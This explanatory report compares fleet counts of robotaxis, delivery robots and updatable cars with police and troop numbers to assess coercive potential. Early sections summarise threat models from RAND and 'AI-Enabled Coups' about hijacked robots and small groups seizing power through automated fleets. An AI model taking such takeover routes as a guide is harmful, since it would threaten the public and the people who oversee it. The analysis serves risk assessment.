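# Size of civilian autonomous fleets compared with police and military forces

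## What is being compared, and what coercive potential means

Civilian autonomous fleets are groups of self-moving machines used in ordinary business, such as driverless passenger cars, delivery drones, small wheeled delivery robots and warehouse robots. Millions of privately owned cars are a related case, because their makers can change the driving software over a network. Governments compel obedience mainly through police forces and armies, and they usually publish the headcounts. Comparing the number of machines with those headcounts is one way to gauge how much physical power over people a company might hold through machines it bought for transport.

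Two reports from 2025 raised the issue. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, warns that an adversary might hijack commercial robots, which it expects to far outnumber the officials who oversee them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group might use advanced AI to seize a state. Neither focuses on a company that lawfully runs a fleet already in service. The attackers in the RAND report are outsiders who break in. *AI-Enabled Coups* deals chiefly with military robots. Its closest example to a civilian operator is an invented scenario in which a chief executive orders the company's robot workforce to manufacture an army of small drones, so the civilian machines build the weapons but do not coerce anyone themselves.

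### The machines

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. It weighs about two tonnes and can block a lane, injure someone, or take its passengers to a place they did not choose. The passenger picks the destination, the fleet operator's software assigns the car, and the car's own driving system steers. The fleet operator is the company that runs a group of machines day to day and can send them instructions.

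Human staff have a limited role. *Advice, not control* (2026), a post by the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes remote workers who advise a car when it requests help, though the car may reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This is the company's own account, published while Congress was pressing it on the subject. Only Waymo's Event Response Team, which works from the United States, can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

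The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American firms the same questions for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and found that remote staff generally guide the car but leave steering, braking and acceleration to it. But Tesla's staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Several companies' cars are built to pull over if the cars cannot reach a remote worker in time. Guidance alone can still matter. For example, the report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

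Delivery drones are light and fast. Zipline, an American drone delivery company, lists a long-range model that carries 4 pounds at 60 miles per hour on round trips of more than 120 miles, and a home-delivery model that carries 6 to 8 pounds at 70 miles per hour within 10 miles of its base. These drones can follow a person or crash into one, but they cannot hold a road or detain anybody. The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed a rule for flights beyond the operator's sight that would make the operating company responsible and require it to appoint an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. The final text was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

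Delivery robots are wheeled boxes that carry meals or parcels along pavements at roughly walking pace. They can do little more to people than get in their way. The operator's software plans their routes, and remote staff help when they run into trouble. Warehouse robots lift shelves, bins and pallets, directed by the software that manages the building. A heavy one can crush a worker or block an aisle, but warehouse robots stay indoors, so a count that includes them adds machines the public never encounters.

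A remotely updatable vehicle is a privately owned car whose maker can change its driving or control software through over-the-air updates, which are sent by wireless network. Physically it can do what a robotaxi can, but a person normally sits at the wheel and decides where it goes. How much an update could do depends on the car. Some have the cameras and electronic steering to drive themselves; in others, software could at most limit the engine or keep the car from starting.

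None of these machines normally carries a weapon, and hardly any outside warehouses have hands. Vermeer and colleagues consider this important because a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. They say that cars could cause traffic jams and collisions or block highways, and that large drones could crash into crowds or vulnerable sites. Their worst cases require someone to load the vehicle with explosives first.

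### The forces

A sworn officer is a police employee with powers of arrest, unlike the civilian staff who answer calls or run laboratories. Officers can stop, search and detain people, and in many countries they carry firearms. Their chain of command ends with a mayor, a governor or an interior minister, depending on the country.

Paramilitary police, such as France's Gendarmerie, Italy's Carabinieri and China's People's Armed Police, do police work with military organisation and heavier equipment. They are awkward to count because they may be classed as police in one set of statistics and as armed forces in another.

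Active-duty personnel are full-time members of the armed forces, excluding reserves. They have the heaviest weapons, but they train mainly to fight other armies, and the law often restricts their use at home. In the United States, for example, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the role of federal troops in law enforcement. Reserves are part-time or former soldiers whom a government can call up, which takes time and usually a public decision. A total that includes both therefore mixes people who are available today with people who have other jobs.

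### Coercive potential

Coercive potential is the ability to make people comply by using or threatening physical harm, obstruction or confinement, whether or not anyone ever uses it. Unused ability counts because a successful threat is one that nobody has to carry out, as the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling points out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He observes that Denmark was almost unharmed in the Second World War by European standards, yet it was violence that made the Danes submit.

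Schelling separates two things that armed force can do. With brute force, a strong enough army can seize ground, expel people, confine them or deny them access, whatever they would prefer. The power to hurt works through the victim's own decision, because the victim gives way to avoid pain. Schelling keeps the word "coercion" for the power to hurt. The definition used here also covers confinement and denial of access, which he counts as brute force. It includes them because police use both kinds of power, and because obstruction is what a fleet of cars can most obviously do. Police often use both kinds in the same institution. Schelling's example is jail, which is forcible restraint when the aim is to keep offenders out of mischief and a threat when the aim is to deter everyone else.

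Brute strength and the power to hurt must be measured differently. Brute strength matters only relative to the strength opposing it, so for a contest over a blocked road it makes sense to ask how many cars there are for each officer and tow truck. The power to hurt depends on what the victims value and whether they know what would make the harm stop, so a strong opponent does not reduce it in the same way. A line of stalled cars across a bridge works as a threat only if somebody states terms and the people stuck behind it believe that whoever stated them can also order the cars away.

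Brute force is also limited to what needs no cooperation, which matters especially for machines without hands. Cars parked bumper to bumper can keep people in or out, but they cannot make anyone unlock a door, sign a paper or go home. A police officer can lead a prisoner to a cell with a hold that hurts only when the prisoner resists, which is Schelling's example of force turning into coercion at close quarters. A fleet operator would need threats for nearly everything that requires cooperation.

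Schelling writes in the chapter that drivers who contest an intersection threaten each other with damage, each hoping that the other values his car or his limbs, and that this tactic fails against an unmanned vehicle. A crowd facing a robotaxi likewise has no driver to frighten. In practice, pedestrians currently have the advantage, because robotaxis are programmed to brake for people and a person can hold one up by standing in front of it. However, whoever controls the software could change how the vehicles respond.

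*Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction to Schelling's ideas for practitioners, reports that many military professionals associate "coercion" with blackmail and "brute force" with indiscriminate killing. In this report, "coercive potential" does not imply wrongdoing. A well-run police force has a great deal of it, and a taxi company may have some without wanting or noticing it.

The police differ from the taxi company more in their right to use force than in their capacity to use it. In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits. This definition does not require the state to own every means of force, and no state ever has. Farmers own tractors and builders own bulldozers,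 and either machine can be used to block a road. A permit to carry passengers gives a fleet operator no right to compel anybody. If the operator used its cars to do so, the state would normally respond with police, courts and the withdrawal of the permit. A comparison of raw numbers therefore leaves out most of what keeps a private fleet harmless. It also leaves out the possibility that a government might direct the fleet itself, which would keep the state's monopoly intact and increase its coercive potential.

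### Scope and cohesion

Political scientists have long had to compare coercive organisations that differ in more than headcount. *Measuring Organizational Power*, an appendix to Levitsky and Way's (2012) study of regimes that hold unfair elections, divides a state's coercive capacity into scope, which is how far the apparatus reaches, and cohesion, which is how reliably its members obey.

They grade each part high, medium or low. High scope requires a large, well-trained and well-equipped security apparatus with an effective presence across the country, and agencies that can monitor the opposition down to the village or neighbourhood. Scope is low if the apparatus is unusually small, badly short of funds or equipment, or missing from significant parts of the country. A large force that operates only in the capital would therefore not be graded high.

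Levitsky and Way rate cohesion as high if there is a bond stronger than pay, such as a recent war fought together, a shared ideology, or ethnic ties to the ruling party in a deeply divided society, or if there is a record of consistently carrying out severe repression. They rate it as low if there is no such bond and there was serious insubordination in the previous decade: attempted coups, open rebellion, mass desertion, or refusal of major orders.

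Three quantities might give a fleet coercive potential, and each has a place in this scheme.

| Quantity | Meaning | Part of coercive capacity | Nearest equivalent in a police force or army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | The number of working machines, stated with its date and whether it counts machines sold, registered or in service | Scope | Number of sworn officers or active-duty personnel |
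| Geographic spread | How the machines lie across territory, including their density and their presence at places that matter | Scope | Stations, patrols and garrisons |
| Central software control | The degree to which one party can stop, change or direct many machines at once | Cohesion | Obedience to orders |

Levitsky and Way's concept of scope only partly fits this comparison. They count training and equipment towards scope, but for machines it is clearer to treat these separately as effect per unit, meaning what one machine or one person can accomplish in a given coercive task. Their high grade for scope also includes surveillance. Robotaxis could provide plenty of it with their cameras, but surveillance alone is not coercion, so it falls outside the definition used here.

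Cohesion is the hardest concept to adapt to cars. A car has no war memories or ideology and will not desert, but it can fail to carry out an order because the network drops, the driving system rejects the advice, or the owner never installs the update. Someone at the company also has to write and send the instruction, and that person can refuse, resign or call a journalist. But a fleet operator might need the cooperation of only a small group of engineers, while a government planning mass repression needs thousands of officers in the streets to go along with it. The loss of human refusal is central to Davidson and colleagues' argument about automated armies.

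Weber argued that organised rule requires both a staff that obeys and the material means of force, and that rulers have to secure the two separately, by paying and honouring the staff and by buying the horses and guns. A robotaxi operator comes close to securing both at once, because it owns the vehicles and also decides what they will do. With privately owned cars the two are separate again, since the household has the keys and the carmaker controls the software updates. A carmaker's count of cars sold is therefore a weaker measure of coercive potential than an operator's count of cars in service, even when it is a thousand times larger.

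### What an observer should watch

A fleet's coercive potential could grow even if its machines kept the same weight, speed and payload and still had no weapons or hands. An operator might add vehicles, extend its service area (the mapped zone within which a robotaxi or delivery fleet operates) to a port or a government quarter, or gain the ability to redirect a whole fleet in one minute, where before it could only dispatch car by car. A city government or transport regulator with limited time would want to know whether fleet size, geographic spread or central software control deserves the closest attention.

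Holding the machines fixed means holding their hardware fixed. A software update that alters how a car behaves around pedestrians therefore counts as a use of central software control, not as a change to the machines, even though it may change what the car can do to people more than a new model would.

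## How many civilian autonomous machines there are

In late 2026, companies had about 12,000 robotaxis worldwide. Amazon had put a million robots into its warehouses by mid-2025, and by the end of that year Tesla had delivered nearly nine million cars that can receive over-the-air updates. The most numerous kinds of machine are also the most limited in what they can do in public.

No public body counts civilian autonomous machines worldwide. The figures come from company announcements, quarterly results, a register in Texas, recall filings and enthusiasts who log the cars they ride in. They do not all measure the same thing, so two correct figures for the same fleet can differ by a factor of two.

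### Robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the largest robotaxi fleet with a recent published count. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported 4,000 vehicles on 19 October 2026. A day later, Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, gave a range of 4,000 to 4,500. In November, Waymo issued two safety recalls that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet in the United States (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

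Tesla's fleet is harder to count. It consists of Model Ys, which Tesla also sells to the public, and Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports that Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that combines riders' reports with public data, listed more than 1,300 of them in early December 2026. Tesla started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars under human supervision. It also runs a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but in May 2026 it still lacked the approvals to carry passengers there without a driver (Insurance Journal, 2026), so those cars do not count as robotaxis.

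The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide publish fleet totals with their results. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and WeRide had more than 2,300 on 31 October, according to *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现* (刘, 2026), which compares their third quarters. The Chinese internet company Baidu, which runs a third large service called Apollo Go, said in 2025 that it had deployed more than 1,000 driverless vehicles. Its fleet has probably grown a good deal since. Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October 2026, and its Dubai fleet doubled in the third quarter, according to *小马智行* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅).

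Among the smaller American operators, Avride had 317 vehicles listed in the Texas register at the end of May 2026, Nuro had 47 and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox had 35 (Quartz, 2026). These counts cover only one state, so each company's total fleet may be larger.

Waymo, Tesla, Pony.ai, WeRide and Apollo Go together have almost 12,000 robotaxis, according to the latest figures for each. American and Chinese companies each account for about half. Counting the cars by where they drive would give a different split. WeRide, for example, earned more than 90 per cent of its third-quarter robotaxi revenue outside China, according to 刘.

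### Delivery vehicles, warehouse robots and humanoids

China's driverless delivery vans may outnumber the world's robotaxis. Neolix, one of several Chinese makers, reported more than 10,000 vans in use by late 2025. The vans carry parcels between depots and neighbourhood collection points and have no cabin for a person. They are smaller and slower than cars but use the same roads, so in a conflict over a blocked street they would be more like robotaxis than like the small robots that deliver meals.

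Small delivery robots number in the thousands. Starship Technologies, which operates on university campuses and in European towns, had more than 2,700 in October 2025. Serve Robotics, which delivers restaurant meals in American cities, passed 2,000 that December.

Drone companies usually publicise the number of deliveries they make rather than the number of aircraft they have. Zipline announced its two-millionth delivery in January 2026, and Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by the end of the decade. Alphabet's drone company, Wing, and the Chinese delivery platform Meituan also tend to report orders and routes. These numbers can make a fleet look far bigger than it is. A drone that made 20 deliveries a day would make about 7,300 a year, so fewer than 140 drones could make a million.

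Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and was using robots in more than 300 buildings. No robotaxi company has a fleet even 1/200 as large. Amazon's million is a count of robots deployed, so it may include some the company has since retired.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, estimates that about 4.66 million industrial robots were in use worldwide at the end of 2024, about two million of them in China. The federation adds up annual installations and assumes that each robot leaves service after 12 years. Most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor, so they have almost no coercive potential outside the factory.

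Humanoid robots could eventually matter more per machine because they have hands, but there are still few of them. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. Many early buyers are laboratories and developers, so shipments overstate the number doing ordinary work.

### Cars that their makers can update

Estimates of "connected cars" often run to hundreds of millions, but a connection alone gives the maker little power over how a car moves. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to include a system that calls the emergency services after a serious crash. It needs a mobile connection but cannot steer the car. Other connected cars can receive new maps or entertainment software, but no updates that affect the brakes.

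Only some connected cars are remotely updatable vehicles, and fewer still can drive themselves safely with nobody watching. Tesla gives the clearest figures for updatable cars. Its annual delivery reports add up to about 8.9 million cars by the end of 2025, though some are now scrap and others have old computers. Recalls give a more careful count by country. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States to change its driver-assistance software, and in January 2024 it recalled about 1.6 million in China. It made both changes over the air, so at those dates Tesla could remotely alter software that affected the driving of at least that many cars in each country.

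The national totals for all makers lie somewhere in the wide gap between these numbers and the whole stock of vehicles. The United States has roughly 290 million registered vehicles. China had about 353 million cars at the end of 2024, and the European Union has about 250 million. Vehicle registers record make, model and age, but not what the maker can change remotely, so they give only an upper limit. People who claim that "hundreds of millions" of cars are under their makers' control are usually using this upper limit as the count.

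Counts of cars that can drive themselves have been especially unreliable. In 2016 Tesla said that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. In January 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded that the cars with an older computer, of which there are millions, would need a new one.

### The counts side by side

| Fleet | Number | Date | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
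| Waymo robotaxis, US | 4,488 | Nov 2026 | Vehicles in a recall of apparently the whole driverless fleet | Rivers |
| Tesla robotaxis, US | Over 1,300 | Dec 2026 | Cars known from riders' reports and public data | Kothari |
| Pony.ai robotaxis, worldwide | 2,768 | 30 Sept 2026 | Company's stated fleet | 刘 |
| WeRide robotaxis, worldwide | Over 2,300 | 31 Oct 2026 | Company's stated fleet | 刘 |
| Apollo Go robotaxis, worldwide | Over 1,000 | 2025 | Driverless vehicles deployed | Baidu |
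| Zoox robotaxis, Texas only | 35 | May 2026 | Vehicles on the state register | Quartz |
| Neolix delivery vans, mainly China | Over 10,000 | Late 2025 | Vans in use | Neolix |
| Starship delivery robots, several countries | Over 2,700 | Oct 2025 | Company's stated fleet | Starship |
| Serve delivery robots, US | Over 2,000 | Dec 2025 | Robots deployed | Serve |
| Zipline drones, several countries | Over 2 million | Jan 2026 | Deliveries since launch, not aircraft | Zipline |
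| Amazon warehouse robots, worldwide | 1 million | July 2025 | Robots deployed | Amazon |
| Industrial robots, worldwide | About 4.66 million | End of 2024 | Estimated working stock | International Federation of Robotics |
| Humanoid robots, worldwide | About 13,000 | 2025 | Shipments in one year | Omdia |
| Tesla cars, worldwide | About 8.9 million | End of 2025 | Cumulative deliveries | Tesla |

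### What the Texas register shows

Of these places, Texas has the most detailed public count of robotaxis. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to carry passengers or goods there in vehicles without a human driver, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' official guide, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The rule covers vehicles that can drive themselves either under set conditions or everywhere. Each company updates its own list of active vehicles.

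In the first Texas lists, Tesla had 42 vehicles and Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). By 1 September, Tesla had 314 and Waymo had 736, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a copy of the state's records. On 17 November, Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家).

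| Date in 2026 | Tesla vehicles on the Texas register | Waymo vehicles on the Texas register |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 42 | 577 |
| 1 September | 314 | 736 |
| 17 November | 1,507 | 1,321 |

On these figures, Tesla had overtaken Waymo in the state, but the register is a poor measure of which company was carrying more people. Tesla's Cybercab total had stayed at 573 since late October, until the company added 200 in a single entry on the afternoon of 17 November. Before that entry, Waymo led by 15 vehicles. A company can take the lead on the register without putting more cars into service. Authorisation is free and does not expire, so a company has little reason to wait until it needs a car before listing it.

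IT之家 cautions that an entry does not show where a car will operate or whether it has started carrying passengers. At the time, the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin, and a video showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a car park in Dallas.

The gap between the number of Cybercabs registered and the number riders had logged was still wide in late November. Tesla registered 285 on Thanksgiving Day, 26 November, bringing the total to 1,107, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). Hale (2026) found in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of them, or 47 per cent. The number in service was probably between 518 and 1,107. Riders may have missed some working cars, especially those added that week, and their count may include cars that Tesla had withdrawn.

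Mileage is one way to check fleet counts. According to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), Waymo's cars averaged 3.90 million miles a week without a human driver from April to June 2026, while Tesla's drove 558,000 in their best week up to late October. Waymo had about 3,800 cars that spring, so each averaged around 1,000 miles a week. At that rate, it would take about 550 cars to match Tesla's best week. A month later, Tesla had nearly three times that many cars registered in Texas alone.

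Mileage comparisons can also be misleading. Musk claimed that Tesla had beaten Waymo in Austin because its cars drove 438,000 miles there in one October week, against 406,000 for Waymo's. Lambert points out that the Waymo figure was a weekly average from the spring, since Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Tesla later announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving.

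A taxi business needs to count the cars that earn fares, but a measure of coercive potential should also include idle cars that their operator could send to block a road. The 50 Cybercabs in Dallas had no passengers but might still belong in that count, depending on whether they had power, working software and a connection. The register does not record any of these. The registered total is best read as an upper limit on the number of cars an operator could send out in Texas, and the riders' total as a cautious lower limit.

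The register will also omit individually owned autonomous cars for personal use, which need no authorisation, according to TxDMV. In November Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy Cybercabs at $29,990, plus $299 a month for the self-driving software, with deliveries from December in the five Texas cities where its robotaxis operate, IT之家 reported. A privately owned Cybercab has no steering wheel for its owner to use, and it would have most of the coercive potential of a robotaxi.

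### Recalls, moving cars and shared fleets

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in May 2026, covers 3,791 automated driving systems. Waymo determined the number by checking each vehicle's software and driverless capability. The filing excludes Waymo vehicles that cannot operate without a driver, so it is a better count of robotaxis than a list of everything the company owns. Recall filings give exact numbers that companies are legally required to get right, and they are especially useful for Waymo because it owns every car involved.

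A recall covers only the machines that share a fault, so it can undercount a fleet. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 fifth-generation systems (NHTSA, 2026). The May recall covered 80 fewer systems but included both the fifth and sixth generations. The difference doesn't measure how much the fleet grew in the five weeks between the recalls, because the June figure leaves out the newest cars.

Adding up separate state or city announcements could also count a car twice when it has only moved. Waymo's nationwide recall totals rose by 697 cars between May and November, while its list in the Texas register rose by 744 over nearly the same period. Since Texas cannot have gained more new driverless cars than the whole country, Waymo must have moved cars there from elsewhere, registered some before they were ready to drive without a person, or both.

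Partnerships create a similar problem. Abroad, Pony.ai supplies the car and its driving system, a ride-hailing platform such as Uber brings the passengers, and a local company manages and maintains the fleet (每日经济新闻 [National Business Daily], *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现*, 2026). All three could truthfully include the same car in their totals. WeRide sells cars to its partners abroad and then takes a share of the revenue for about six years, according to 刘, so its fleet count may include cars that its partners own.

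In these partnerships no single company is clearly the fleet operator. 虎嗅 warns that Chinese companies define their fleets differently and that readers should not rank them on numbers alone. The same caution applies to comparisons with Waymo, which owns its cars and writes their software.

### Growth and company targets

Waymo's fleet grew by about 46 per cent in a year. A recall in late 2025 covered 3,067 of its driving systems, according to NHTSA, and the fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. The earlier figure included only the fifth generation, so the true rate may be a little lower. WeRide's fleet grew faster, from over 1,800 robotaxis at the end of July to over 2,300 at the end of October, or about 28 per cent in three months. Tesla's list in Texas grew 36-fold in under six months, but from only 42 cars.

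Waymo would have to grow much faster than it has so far to meet its announced targets. Herger reports that the company expected to have 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and about 20,000 by the end of 2027. Between May and November it added roughly 100 driverless cars a month. To reach 8,000 on time, it would have to add about 3,500 in December alone. It could come closer if it counts imported cars that are not yet in service, since it planned to have imported 5,100 vehicles from the Chinese maker Zeekr by the end of the year.

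Waymo would have to add nearly 1,200 cars a month, about 12 times its recent pace, to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. Supply looks like a bigger obstacle than money. Herger cites an estimate of $98,000 to $115,000 for each finished Zeekr, compared with $200,000 for the older Jaguar, so the extra 15,500 cars would cost less than $2 billion, and Waymo had just borrowed $5 billion. But the United States bans imports of Chinese cars that contain connected or autonomous software, and charges a 127.5 per cent tariff on those that do not.

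Pony.ai aims to have 3,500 robotaxis by the end of 2026. To get there, it must add 732 in three months, a rate close to WeRide's. Pony.ai and its partners, including Uber, have also committed to deploying more than 4,000 vehicles, over 2,000 of them in five European cities, according to 每日经济新闻. These deployments depend on the partners buying the cars and local authorities letting them operate. Gil (2026) reported in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* that Uber's original agreement with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro called for at least 20,000 robotaxis. In June 2026, when Gil wrote, the service had not yet opened in its first city.

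Robotaxi companies have a commercial reason to keep trying to expand their fleets. Pony.ai's finance chief said the company would need at least 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis before it generated more cash than it used, according to 刘. That is 14 to 18 times its fleet in September. A company that stops at a few thousand cars may never cover its research costs, so even operators that don't want to dominate a city have to aim for fleets several times larger than any that exists.

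Tesla has the most ambitious goals. The pay award its shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 includes targets of a million robotaxis in operation and a million robots delivered. These targets are conditions for a payment, not forecasts. The robotaxi target is about 770 times the fleet that Robotaxi Tracker counted in December 2026. If that fleet doubled every year, it would reach a million in about 2036. The robot target is nearly 80 times the number of humanoids that all manufacturers together shipped in 2025.

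Tesla also plans a plant near Berlin that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, IT之家 reported. The company would still need permits, and buyers or passengers, for the cars. Musk's earlier forecasts are a reason for caution. In autumn 2025 he expected 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, before lowering expectations, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla reached that scale long after the deadline. It had 42 robotaxis in all of Texas five months later, and passed 500 on the state register within another six months.

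## How many police and troops there are, and the ratios

The United States has about 120 police officers for every robotaxi, but nearly three Teslas that can receive driving-software updates for every police officer. Whether civilian machines outnumber the police therefore depends mainly on which machines one counts. In some cities it also depends on which police forces one includes and how many officers are on duty.

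### Police and troops in six jurisdictions

| Jurisdiction | Police officers | Police per 100,000 inhabitants | Active-duty personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 751,989 (Oct 2025) | 220 | 1,302,800 (authorised for fiscal 2026) |
| China | 1.4–1.9 million (estimates) | 100–135 | 2,035,000 (estimate) |
| European Union | 1,537,588 (2023) | 340 | About 1.3 million (2025) |
| United Kingdom | About 169,000 (2026) | 240 | 141,900 (July 2026) |
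| India | About 2.1 million (2020) | 150 | About 1.48 million |
| Japan | About 260,000 (mid-2020s) | 210 | About 220,000 (2025) |

The number of police per 100,000 inhabitants is one kind of force ratio, which is the number of security personnel divided by the number of opponents or inhabitants in a place. India has more police officers than any other jurisdiction in the table, but the European Union has more than twice as many per inhabitant.

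The American police figure comes from the FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2025* (2026), which counts full-time sworn officers on the payroll on 31 October. Police agencies report voluntarily, so the total can rise when more of them take part, even if they hire no one. The count excludes private police and probably most of the country's federal agents, who numbered about 137,000 in 2020.

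The American military figure is Congress's target for the end of the fiscal year, from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The armed forces have asked for 40,100 more troops in fiscal 2027. USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?* reports 2.12 million troops in March 2026, of whom 64 per cent, or about 1.36 million, were on active duty. The Coast Guard, which the Congressional Research Service excludes, probably explains most of the difference between the two figures.

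The European police total is from Eurostat's *Police, court and prison personnel statistics* (2025). The think tanks Bruegel and the Kiel Institute put the number of troops in the EU and the United Kingdom at a combined 1.47 million in 2025. Excluding British troops leaves about 1.3 million, divided among 27 governments.

England and Wales had the equivalent of 145,886 full-time police officers in March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026). Scotland and Northern Ireland add about 23,000. The British armed forces had 182,980 personnel in July 2026, including reserves, according to *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026). Full Fact's *What size are the UK’s armed forces?* breaks this total down into 137,480 regulars, 4,420 Gurkhas (soldiers recruited in Nepal), 32,130 volunteer reserves and 8,950 others. The table counts only the regulars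 and Gurkhas, who together are fewer than the police.

India's police figure is an official count from the start of 2020, when more than half a million posts were vacant. Japan's Self-Defense Forces have also struggled to recruit and are about a tenth below their authorised strength of 247,000.

### China's numbers are estimates

Since 2019 the Chinese government has put its active military force at 2 million, a rounded total that it does not break down by branch (Mei and Blasko 2024, *Back to the Basics*). The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, estimates the size of each branch in its yearbook, *The Military Balance*. Mei and Blasko call the institute's figures educated guesses. The IISS total of 2,035,000 is close to the official one. The Pentagon's total was 2.185 million in 2023, and Mei and Blasko suspect that it included uniformed civilians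 by mistake.

Estimates of the number of police differ by much more. StrategyPage's *Paramilitary* gives about 1.4 million local police, WorldAtlas' *List of Countries By Number of Police Officers* gives about 1.6 million, and the encyclopedia article *People's Police (China)* gives 1.8 to 1.9 million. None of these is a strong source, and the ratios below use the whole range.

Chinese police are hard to count partly because they work with large numbers of assistants who are not full police officers. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP, 2023) cites an estimate for 2017 of 212 police, assistant police and other security staff per 100,000 people nationally, and 478 in Xinjiang. The national rate implies a total of about 3 million, roughly twice the lowest estimate of police officers alone.

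### Paramilitary forces and reserves

Neither column of the table includes the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. The IISS estimates it has 500,000 members. The Pentagon has used a figure of 660,000, which Mei and Blasko trace to a 2006 Chinese government document. The force's main task is internal security, so it belongs in any comparison with a civilian fleet. Including it would raise China's police total by between a quarter and nearly a half.

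How paramilitaries are counted matters even more in India. WorldAtlas' *The Largest Armies In The World* lists about 1.6 million of them there, more than the 1.48 million active-duty troops. Indian states run their own armed police battalions, which may appear in both the police and the paramilitary counts, so adding the two could count some people twice.

Reserves would add 766,600 people in the United States, according to USAFacts, and 1,155,000 in India, according to WorldAtlas. The IISS estimates China's reserves at 510,000, a figure Mei and Blasko believe dates from 2009. They also describe a Chinese militia of perhaps 8 million, though many of its members may exist only on paper. With everyone included, China's armed forces would number about 11 million, more than five times the active-duty figure. Our World in Data warns that figures from *The Military Balance* leave out people who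 are not on active duty and that some are estimates.

Troops are worth counting only if a government would use them at home, which has become more likely in the United States. The 2026 *Military Balance* notes that the American military expanded its support for border security and domestic law enforcement, according to Defence24's *Global military balance in 2026*. The ratios below count police and troops separately.

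### Ratios for each kind of machine

The American count of about 6,200 robotaxis combines Waymo's 4,488 cars, Tesla's roughly 1,300, and the 399 that three smaller companies had in Texas. The Chinese count of 6,000 is rougher because it combines the worldwide fleets of Pony.ai, WeRide and Apollo Go, which include some cars abroad, and because the Apollo Go figure is from 2025.

| Machines | Number | Machines per 1,000 police officers | Machines per 1,000 active-duty personnel |
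|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Robotaxis | About 6,200 | 8 | 5 |
| Serve delivery robots | Over 2,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Teslas in the December 2023 software recall | Over 2 million | 2,700 | 1,500 |
| All registered vehicles (upper limit) | About 290 million | 386,000 | 223,000 |
| **China** | | | |
| Robotaxis | About 6,000 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Neolix delivery vans | Over 10,000 | 5–7 | 5 |
| Industrial robots | About 2 million | 1,100–1,400 | 1,000 |
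| Teslas in the January 2024 software recall | About 1.6 million | 800–1,100 | 800 |
| All cars (upper limit) | About 353 million | 186,000–252,000 | 173,000 |
| **European Union** | | | |
| All cars (upper limit) | About 250 million | 163,000 | 188,000 |

Police officers outnumber robotaxis by more than 100 to one in the United States and by more than 200 to one in China. Even if Waymo reached its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, there would be 38 American police officers for each car. If Tesla reached its target of a million robotaxis, they would outnumber the country's police officers.

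Europe has few robotaxis so far. Pony.ai and its partners plan to put 2,000 in European cities. If all of them were in the EU, there would be nearly 770 police officers for each robotaxi. No operator has reported a large fleet in the United Kingdom, India or Japan.

Remotely updatable cars outnumber police in the United States, where one carmaker can change the driving software of at least 2.7 cars per police officer. In China, there are about as many Teslas as police, so whether updatable cars outnumber police there depends on cars from Chinese carmakers. The country had about 31 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars at the end of 2024, and many can receive over-the-air updates. If updates could reach the brakes or steering of one in five of these cars, there would be 3 to 4.5 such cars per police officer, with control of the updates divided among dozens of companies.

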